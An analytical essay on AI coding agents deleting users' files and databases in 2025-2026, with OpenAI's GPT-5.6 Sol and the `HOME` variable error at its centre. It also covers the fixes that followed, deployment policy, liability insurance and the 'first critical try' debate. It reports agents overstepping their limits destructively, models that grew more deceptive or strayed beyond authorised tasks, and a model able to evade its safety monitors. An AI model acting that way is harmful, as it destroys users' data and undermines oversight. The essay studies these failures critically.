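The error resembles the home-directory deletions of the previous winter, in which the shell expanded a tilde into a path the agent had not intended. This mistake is easier to understand, because the cleanup command is correct if the earlier change is still in effect. To catch the error at an approval prompt, a person would have to remember how an earlier command had changed the variable and know whether the harness had kept the same shell open.

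Sottiaux's explanation does not obviously account for Lemos's loss. It was about deleted files, and a production database normally runs on a server, where deleting a developer's home directory wouldn't affect it. Sottiaux also described only the most common circumstances and did not claim to explain every July report.

OpenAI also said the deletions were extremely rare, though it can count only those that users report. In a longer extract that Slashdot quoted from the post, Sottiaux accepted that the system should not behave this way even when a user has turned off the protections.

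### The fixes, and whether deletions stopped

OpenAI changed the harness first. According to Vaughan, Codex version 0.144.5, released on July 16, expanded its detector for dangerous commands. The detector already recognized `rm -rf`, and the update added the same options written separately or in full, as in `rm -f -r` and `rm --recursive --force`, along with some deletions built up indirectly.

This is still a filter on wording, so it can miss deletions that are worded differently. Codex already recognized the ordinary form of the command before July 16, so either the agent had written its deletions another way or the detector had not stopped them in full-access mode.

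Sottiaux promised clearer documentation, more encouragement to use safer permission modes, further safeguards and a post-mortem. By late August, two secondhand summaries described what OpenAI had done:

| Change | Reported by |
|---|---|
| Codex receives an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `HOME` for temporary folders | Daily News |
| Stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletions | Daily News |
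| Reinforcement learning against destructive behavior | Daily News |
| Deletion commands verify their target before they run | Renascence |
| Users can no longer enter full-access mode unintentionally | Renascence |

Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* gives no dates for the individual changes. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* is dated August 20, 2026, and relies on The Decoder.

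Verifying the target is the most useful of these changes, because a check that works out what `$HOME` refers to when the command runs would catch the July error even if the model repeated it. The last change matters because, if users could enter full-access mode by accident, some of those who lost files may never have agreed to work without protection, which makes it harder to blame them for choosing the setting.

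The new training did not immediately help people using Codex. OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 for ChatGPT on August 6, but Codex still used the July versions, according to OpenAI's card for that update. At least until then, Codex users relied on changes made outside the model.

Another deletion followed on August 4, when a Codex user on Windows asked the agent to review the files that record earlier sessions and the agent deleted the user's home directory. Vaughan (2026), in *Data as Code*, traces the deletion command to Codex's own safety instructions. The session files contained a copy of those instructions, and the Bash shell ran part of that text as code.

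This deletion was unrelated to setting `HOME` to a temporary folder, so it doesn't show that the fix for that error failed. But such a fix is narrow, since an instruction not to reuse system variables wouldn't have helped. A check on the deletion's target might have, and a sandbox that limited writing to the project folder should have.

Reports continued with the next generation of models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger describes giving GPT-6 Sol a simple job on a rented Linux server. The agent allegedly damaged several containers and systemd, the software that starts and manages a Linux machine's services, at a cost of more than $10,000. This is one unconfirmed complaint. The evidence shows that OpenAI fixed a particular error, but there is no public count of deletions per session before and after August to show whether unrecoverable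 losses became rarer.

### How the score could rise while users lost data

Users had lost data while the avoidance score was still high. GPT-5.3-Codex had already scored 0.88 when a user of GPT-5.4 reported a loss in the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The user had asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder, but it began deleting drive C instead. The user lost about 700 gigabytes, including years of personal files.

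The simplest explanation is that the test covers a different mistake. It checks whether an agent preserves edits that get in the way of its task. The person who lost drive C had asked for a deletion, and the agent got the target wrong; no conflicting edits were involved. The July error was also about the target. A model could learn never to revert a user's edits and still misread a path, and the training OpenAI described would do little to correct that.

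The score also counts all failures equally. Overwriting one paragraph and overwriting a whole file could each count as one failed task, though both are far less serious than wiping a drive. If training removes most of the small errors but none of the catastrophic ones, the score will rise sharply while the worst losses continue.

More use could also have increased the losses. The failure rate on OpenAI's test fell from 34 percent for GPT-5-Codex to 12 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, a factor of 2.8. Even if the rate of real errors had fallen as much, the total would still have grown if people had given agents more than 2.8 times as much work in which such errors could happen. OpenAI designed the test to make failure likely, so the 12 percent doesn't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

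Finally, OpenAI's avoidance score measures the model's behavior, but the risk of data loss also depends on the settings users choose. Another user in the same thread turned on full-access mode because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. About 240 gigabytes then disappeared from drive D. People may also supervise a more reliable model less or give it access to more of their machine, and the score would not reflect that change.

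The test still has value. The rise to 0.88 was probably a real improvement for people who edit files alongside an agent, and GPT-5.6's lower score was a warning that happened to precede serious losses. But it can't be said to have predicted the `HOME` error. OpenAI's simulation came closer to doing so, because its monitor checked for any serious action outside the user's request.

### A correct forecast and the decision to release

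The simulation predicted that Sol would go beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, and the events of July were consistent with that. It did not identify the `HOME` error, so engineers could not have used it to find what to repair, and it did not estimate how many customers would lose files. OpenAI had also cautioned that the results mainly indicated risk inside the company, since its employees use the model differently from customers.

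OpenAI disclosed the finding in the first of six points at the beginning of the card. It said it was releasing Sol anyway because the absolute rates were low, the model had greatly sped up work inside OpenAI, and broad access would help defenders fix security flaws before attackers could use them. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model, particularly during long coding jobs, and said that reducing such behavior was a major focus for future models.

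These are reasonable considerations, but "low" isn't precise enough to judge the decision by. One wiped home directory per 100,000 sessions would be a low rate, but at a million sessions a day, ten directories would be wiped daily. The benefits and harms also fall on different people. OpenAI's employees could decide that the extra speed was worth the risk to their own work, while a customer who hadn't read the card might not know that the risk had grown.

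OpenAI was noticeably more careful about cybersecurity than about accidental deletions, for which it had removed the cautious prompting. It reported that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and accepted that this would inconvenience some legitimate users. It called this its iterative deployment approach, "starting conservatively" and improving with experience. The formal risk thresholds in the card cover biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a rise in accidental data loss did not by itself cross any of them.

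OpenAI could have restricted Sol without delaying it, by offering it in Codex only with the sandbox on for the first few weeks and leaving GPT-5.5 available to people who needed full access. This would have annoyed some developers, including those whose ordinary work the sandbox blocked. But it would have prevented most of the deletions Sottiaux described, while still letting OpenAI's staff learn how Sol behaved. Vaughan found no reported deletions with the sandbox on. In its 2025 account of iterative deployment, OpenAI had foreseen releasing some systems only into restricted environments.

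### From a warning to a blocking test

By September, OpenAI required some models to pass alignment tests before they could be used more widely inside the company, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It also introduced an initial period of restricted use and monitoring that alerts a person who can stop the model's work. OpenAI had tightened its controls after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and again when it realized how capable Astra might be at hacking. The changes therefore can't be credited to the July deletions alone.

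The new requirements affected training as well as release. In its account of Astra's preparation, OpenAI reports that it paused a large reinforcement learning run when the requirements came in and restarted it on August 28. It was still holding back some smaller runs.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office environments. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity behavior. OpenAI also extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools.

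Astra received half as many flags as Sol, which is an improvement over Sol but may not be one over GPT-5.5. If Sol had received twice as many flags as GPT-5.5 on the same test, Astra would only match GPT-5.5. Some of the reduction might also come from behavior the monitors missed. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when told to try. OpenAI later added to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

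The clearest test of the new process was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had called off the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

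The second problem is close to what OpenAI had found in Sol before July. OpenAI published that earlier finding and released Sol with advice to supervise it. Less than three months later, a similar finding was enough to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Astra may have performed much worse than Sol, so the two decisions don't prove that OpenAI had become less willing to accept risk. But this time OpenAI acted before any customer could lose data to the model.

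Blocking a release has a commercial cost, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The delay in this case was fairly short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

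## Whether learning from release still works when errors are actions

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and repaired it afterward, but it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote about this choice for years, called the first approach trial and error and the second trial without error. He thought modern societies relied too little on learning from error.

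In *Trial Without Error*, a letter about the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people who must know how everything will turn out before they act can never do anything new. The steam engine would have failed such a standard. Proving that no harm will occur also takes enormous resources, because imaginable dangers vastly outnumber real ones and someone has to rule out each of them. Those resources are then unavailable when a danger that nobody imagined arrives. Wildavsky called the ability to recover from such a danger resilience. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, quotes his definition: "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest".

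AEI (2024), a Washington think tank, used this argument against a California AI safety bill after the governor had vetoed it. It said that a government committee can't choose the right safety measures in advance.

Wildavsky, the best-known defender of trial and error, did make exceptions. In the 1979 letter he wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overwhelm a society's ability to respond, and that he would want to limit nuclear power if it came to dominate the energy industry. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky also accepted in his 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm.

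In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) suggest that trial and error can break down when errors are catastrophic, can't be reversed, take too long to show up, or have too many sources to watch. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took some 25 years to accumulate. They still found that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they expected. Beekeepers noticed dying bees soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s, simple experiments confirmed the cause, and by the 1890s experts were telling orchardists not to spray until their trees had finished blossoming.

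For coding agents, learning from release depends on five conditions. Someone has to notice the failure, the loss has to be limited, and someone has to be able to act afterward. The fix has to reach other users and products, and arrive before the failure recurs many times.

### How well the record meets these conditions

Deletions are easier to notice than the effects of DDT. Crane's customers discovered the missing bookings within a day, and most people who lose a home directory find out at once. Less obvious damage, such as an overwritten file that the agent never mentions, can take longer to notice.

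The developer also has to hear about an error to learn from it. Replit, Railway and OpenAI responded to posts that attracted wide attention, while users of Google's forum mostly heard that staff would investigate. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) observes that incident databases draw on news reports and therefore miss whatever journalists don't find newsworthy. It suggests requiring companies to report harmful events. For coding agents, such a rule would work only if the owners of deleted data told the companies what they had lost.

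The worst well-documented losses so far have destroyed one person's files or disrupted one company and its customers. The access people had given the agents limited the damage far more than the agents' own restraint did. Wolak's system folders survived because his account had no permission to delete them, and the agent at PocketOS could delete only what its token covered. Giving agents more access therefore raises the limit on the damage they can do.

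Lemkin and Crane recovered their data, but Gupta, Wolak and the developer with 48,218 missing files apparently did not. The companies that make the agents could still act after every one of these losses, because none affected their engineers, their code or their ability to ship an update. Iterative deployment requires only that the company can still learn, so it can work as designed even when a user loses everything.

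Learning from release has worked least well at spreading fixes. After Lemkin's case, Replit separated its databases, which protected its other customers but not people using other services. Stray tildes led both Claude Code and Cursor to wipe home directories. About seven months after the best-known Claude Code case, GPT-5.6 made a closely related mistake with the `HOME` variable in Codex. Even within one company, a fix can be narrow, as Anthropic's was for Windows junctions.

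Repairs within a single product have often been fast. Replit announced its changes within 72 hours, and OpenAI updated Codex's command filter within days of the first reports about GPT-5.6. But users were still reporting wiped drives in Antigravity more than seven months after Google learned of the first case.

### Losses before a fix, in invented numbers

How much the delay matters depends on how often the failure happens. Suppose people run a million agent sessions a day, a newly introduced flaw causes one unrecoverable loss per ten million sessions, and a fix reaches everyone after 30 days. The expected number of losses is

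1,000,000 × 30 ÷ 10,000,000 = 3

The first loss comes after ten days on average, which leaves the developer 20 days to find and fix the cause. Most defenders of iterative deployment would accept three people permanently losing data so that 30 million sessions could go ahead, and so would many users if they didn't know in advance who the three would be.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the fix takes 300 days, 30 losses will occur. If the fix is optional and covers only half of all sessions, the other half will keep producing about 18 losses a year. The assumed rate also looks very optimistic compared with the nearest real measurement. Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in about one session in 1,900, which would mean about 16,000 cases in the same 30 days, though owners could eventually repair some of that damage.

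So far we have assumed that every loss is equally large. Now suppose that most losses cost the owner $10,000, but one in a thousand costs $100 million because the agent was working on something like a hospital's records. The average cost per loss rises from $10,000 to about $110,000, and the expected total for the 30 days rises from $30,000 to about $330,000. Yet the chance that the large loss happens before the fix is only about 0.3 percent. In the other 99.7 percent of cases, the developer sees a few small losses, fixes the flaw and concludes that the harm was modest, without learning how large a rare loss could be.

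Suppose instead that the sessions fail together because of a shared cause. Each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something, such as a faulty update, makes 100 sessions destroy data at once. The expected number of losses over 30 days is still three, but about 97 percent of such periods pass with no losses, and nearly all the rest have 100 on a single day. A developer who watches carefully for a month will probably find nothing to fix. Once the failure happens, it makes no difference whether the repair takes an hour or 30 days, because all 100 users have already lost their data.

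Errors by coding agents are quite likely to share a cause, because many people run the same model inside the same harness and both can change overnight. The July deletions were a mild example, in which the way one model tended to use one variable affected several users within days of a general release.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a method for valuing the difference between a reversible action and an irreversible one. Arrow and Fisher developed it for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Fisher restates the simplest version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). An owner can develop a piece of land now or later. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn next year how valuable the untouched land is. If the owner preserves the land this year, both choices remain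 open next year.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that proposes to delete an old folder. Suppose the space freed by deleting it is worth 1 unit today and a total of 3 from tomorrow on. Waiting a day gives up the first unit. Tomorrow a colleague will report whether the folder holds the only copy of something important. There is a 4 percent chance that it does, in which case keeping it is worth 50, and otherwise keeping it is worth nothing.

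An owner who works only with averages values keeping the folder at 0.04 × 50 = 2, which is less than 3. This owner would delete it tomorrow anyway, so it makes sense to delete it today and collect the full 4. An owner who waits for the answer keeps the folder if it matters and deletes it if it doesn't, which is worth

0.04 × 50 + 0.96 × 3 = 4.88

Waiting is therefore better. The option value is the gain from deciding after the answer arrives:

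E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete]) = 4.88 − 3 = 1.88

Here E is the average over what the colleague might report. This quantity is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner being unusually afraid of risk. Fisher admits that he, like generations of other analysts, ignored it by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages.

This is a good argument for Railway's 48-hour delay and for the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built. Both turn an immediate deletion into a pending one with very little drawback. But an OECD guide to the method adds that waiting has this value only if there is an opportunity to learn more in the meantime, so a two-day delay gains nothing if nobody looks at the folder.

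The condition also limits what the theory implies about releasing a model. In Fisher's version, information about the land arrives with time, whatever the owner does. Wildavsky argued that much of what people know about a technology comes only from using it, and that fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. A company that withholds a model for six months without studying it will know little more afterward. The case for delaying a single deletion is therefore much stronger than the case for delaying a product's release, unless tests or a small pilot can supply the information beforehand.

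Testing can also harm others. In summer 2026, models that developers were still testing affected outside organizations that had not agreed to take part. In one case, the developer didn't know for about a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

### The case for learning from release

People who think the approach still works can point to the limited damage so far. Between July 2025 and December 2026, agents went from a novelty to a standard tool, often with access to everything on a developer's computer, yet no publicly reported deletion in that time did lasting harm far beyond the owner and the owner's customers. Most of the well-known cases also led to lasting fixes, such as Replit's development databases, Railway's delay and Prisma's removal of the shadow database.

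The repairs suggest that people can make many agent actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread and cause trouble much as earlier technologies did, count this among the ordinary tools for controlling it. They would design systems so that people can reverse any action that changes something, give each program only the access it needs, and add circuit breakers that halt operations when a safety limit is crossed. Their general strategy is resilience, which they describe as acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. On this view, release can be safe even if agents still make errors often, as long as people can undo those errors or limit the damage.

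Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets to reward safety. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo leads, while Cruise, which moved faster and had a worse safety record, lost its license and fell behind. They argue that organizations won't give a system consequential work until it has proved reliable at less critical work.

That last claim doesn't fit the record well, because individuals and small companies don't adopt tools the way airlines do. The developer who lost 22 tables on Supabase had given a new model access to live data within minutes of starting, and PocketOS's agent reached production without anyone deciding that it should.

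The comparison with cars only partly fits coding agents. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that people can usually trace a crash to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately, whereas the harms of social media are much harder to attribute. Coding agents fall in between. After PocketOS lost its data, there was a case for blaming Cursor, Anthropic, Railway or Crane, and customers can't easily switch to a safer product if they can't tell which one failed.

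### The case against

Critics can accept all the repairs and still object that each company seems to have needed its own accident first. If learning from failure worked well, every company that sells a coding agent would have learned from the first wiped home directory. Several of the remedies, like Replit's second database, were also already standard practice, so it's hard to credit release with discovering them.

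The best answer is that these mistakes have different causes, even though they look alike. A tilde, a stray backslash, a junction and a reused variable all lead to the wrong folder being erased, but a filter for one won't catch the others. Repairs below the agent, such as in the database or operating system, can cover all of them at once. For example, Railway now delays the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, whichever company's agent deletes it. This convincingly shows what is possible, but not that anyone will do it, because the companies that run databases and operating systems didn't cause the errors and may not see them as theirs to fix.

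Users also bypass protections, as they did with approval prompts and sandboxes. Any fix that slows users down gives them a reason to bypass it, so a developer can find and ship the right fix and still see the same losses.

Defenders can say that these users were responding sensibly to bad guards. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than people reading prompts did, and it didn't interrupt anyone. Most people probably have little reason to switch off protection that doesn't interrupt them. This argument is less reassuring about people who had already chosen full-access mode, whose setting Anthropic left in place.

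The objection about fairness is harder to answer. Wildavsky accepted that pioneers suffer from a technology's early mistakes, and thought that later generations would share the harm and pass some of the benefits back. His pioneers were innovators who had chosen to try something new, but the person whose home directory Claude Code emptied was a customer. That customer got nothing back, although Anthropic got the bug report and later users got a better product.

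Wildavsky wrote that the relevant question is who will bear which risks. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, went further and argued that the least acceptable technologies are those that benefit many people but concentrate the losses on a few "hapless victims", and that spreading the financial loss is itself a form of resilience. Katzman was surprised that Wildavsky had attacked the system of lawsuits for damages, since compensation might make people more willing to accept new risks.

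### Who pays

At present the data's owner usually bears the loss, because vendors cap their liability in their standard terms. Hua and colleagues note that Replit's chief executive publicly promised Lemkin a refund, though only as a gesture of goodwill. A customer who wants more has to prove what the agent did, often from logs that belong to the vendor.

Broader liability would give developers a direct reason to prevent losses, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that causes are often uncertain and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful work. The PocketOS case is a good example of uncertain causes.

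Hua and colleagues propose a form of insurance that would settle claims without a lawsuit. The company that provides the agent makes specific promises, such as that the agent won't take destructive action without permission. It deposits money in an account controlled by a program on a blockchain, a shared public record that the company can't alter. While the agent works, software in the harness records each tool call and approval, and sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record. If anyone later changed the record, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

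A user who believes the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts down a small deposit. An independent verifier then checks the record against the promise. If the agent broke it, the user receives a fixed payment and gets the deposit back. If not, the company keeps the deposit. The company has three days to hand over its records. If it doesn't, or if the records don't match, the user wins by default, which gives the company a strong incentive to keep honest logs.

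The researchers tested the system on three sets of agent tasks. It detected at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8 percent after they changed the harness to record permissions and important actions in a structured form. It wrongly found a violation in about 7 percent of the runs without one, with both versions of the harness.

Some of the losses since July 2025 would probably have qualified for payment. A promise never to delete anything outside the project folder covers a wiped home directory, provided the log shows the path. It would be harder to show that the loss from the script that followed 614 junctions qualifies, because the log might show only that the agent ran a script to clear an old mirror, which was part of its job. People in full-access mode might also get nothing under a promise about permission, since they approved everything in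 advance. The payment is a fixed sum chosen by the provider, so it could be far too small for someone who lost a company's records and generous for someone who lost a test folder.

The price would depend mostly on how common losses are. In the invented example, three losses of $10,000 spread over thirty million sessions cost a tenth of a cent per session. Including the rare $100 million loss raises that to about one cent. If losses really are as rare as OpenAI says, companies could compensate victims for very little. They may have other reasons not to, such as fraud and the difficulty of valuing somebody's files. Still, an offer to insure users would be better evidence of a low rate than a statement that deletions are extremely rare.

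A payment might cover the cost of rebuilding a database, but it won't bring back 15 years of family photographs. It can still shift part of the cost to the company that is in a position to learn from the loss.

### Irreversible for one user and for everyone

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. For learning from failure, the useful distinction is who can still act afterward. A wiped home directory may be a permanent loss for its owner, but other people can still act, including the engineers who can prevent the next deletion. After a loss that is irreversible for everyone, nobody would be able to make that fix.

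Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) that developers will at some point run a system capable of killing everyone if its goals are wrong. They have to succeed on that "first critical try", because nobody would survive to make a second. He thinks people would solve the problem within a century if they had unlimited retries.

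Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but he doubts that enough of this knowledge will carry over to stronger ones. A weak system may never show the problems that matter in a strong one, and a patch that works at one level of capability may fail at the next. His main example is a system that behaves well to deceive its testers. If such deception appears about midway through the sequence of problems, roughly half of the problems would first appear when systems could already hide them.

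Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), that there is a critical try, but he argues that researchers can learn useful things before it by deliberately studying deception in weaker systems. The later problems hardly matter unless researchers solve deception, and once they do, they can study those problems too. He worries that because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, failures in the market may never force them to solve it before it's too late.

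Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, notes that any sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. The moon landing worked the first time because engineers had learned enough in safer settings that resembled it. The dispute is therefore about whether safer settings will resemble the dangerous one closely enough. Anthropic has described a plan that depends on this resemblance. Its staff would look for signs of misalignment during development, undo part of the training when they find some, and try again, with further monitoring after release. The plan allows retries only for problems that leave visible signs. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues instead that if people can generally fix the problems they can see, most of the danger lies in hidden problems, and safety research should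 concentrate on those.

The deletions provide almost no evidence about the technical side of this dispute. The agents that wiped drives had misread a path or guessed at a permission, and the damage was usually obvious afterward. None of the evidence suggests that they were hiding a goal until they had more power. Developers' record of repairing such mistakes, good or bad, wouldn't show whether they could detect a system that was.

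The deletions are better evidence about Christiano's worry, because they show how companies behave when they have a warning and a product to sell. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the warning from its own simulation, and Anthropic and Google left their sandboxes off by default. Conditions for learning were favorable, since the failures were visible, the losses were small and the remedies were known. Fast correction would therefore have been only mildly reassuring, and the slow correction that occurred is a bad sign for cases where failures are harder to see.

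A fair reply is that companies may have been casual about deletions because the stakes were low, and may be more careful where the stakes are high. OpenAI put much stricter safeguards on Sol's hacking abilities than on its tendency to delete things, and it later stopped GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. The strength of this reply depends on whether a company can recognize a high-stakes failure in advance, which Yudkowsky doubts.

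There is a wide range of possible harms between one user's loss and everyone's, and the deletions are most relevant to these. Carlsmith considers AI systems that seek power separately, without a common plan. People have time to contain each attempt if the attempts are spread over a long period, but may not if many come close together. The same applies to accidental deletions with a shared cause.

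Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause "catastrophically widespread data loss". They answer that such concentration would be a bigger problem than the accident, and recommend spreading control among many companies. But different companies' products can use the same model. Cursor and Antigravity can both run Anthropic's Claude, so a fault in Claude could appear in both on the same day. Backups and delayed deletion would limit the damage whichever model failed, but someone has to set them up beforehand. Kapoor and Narayanan later acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), which is mainly about misuse, that the US government's record on building resilience had been "underwhelming".
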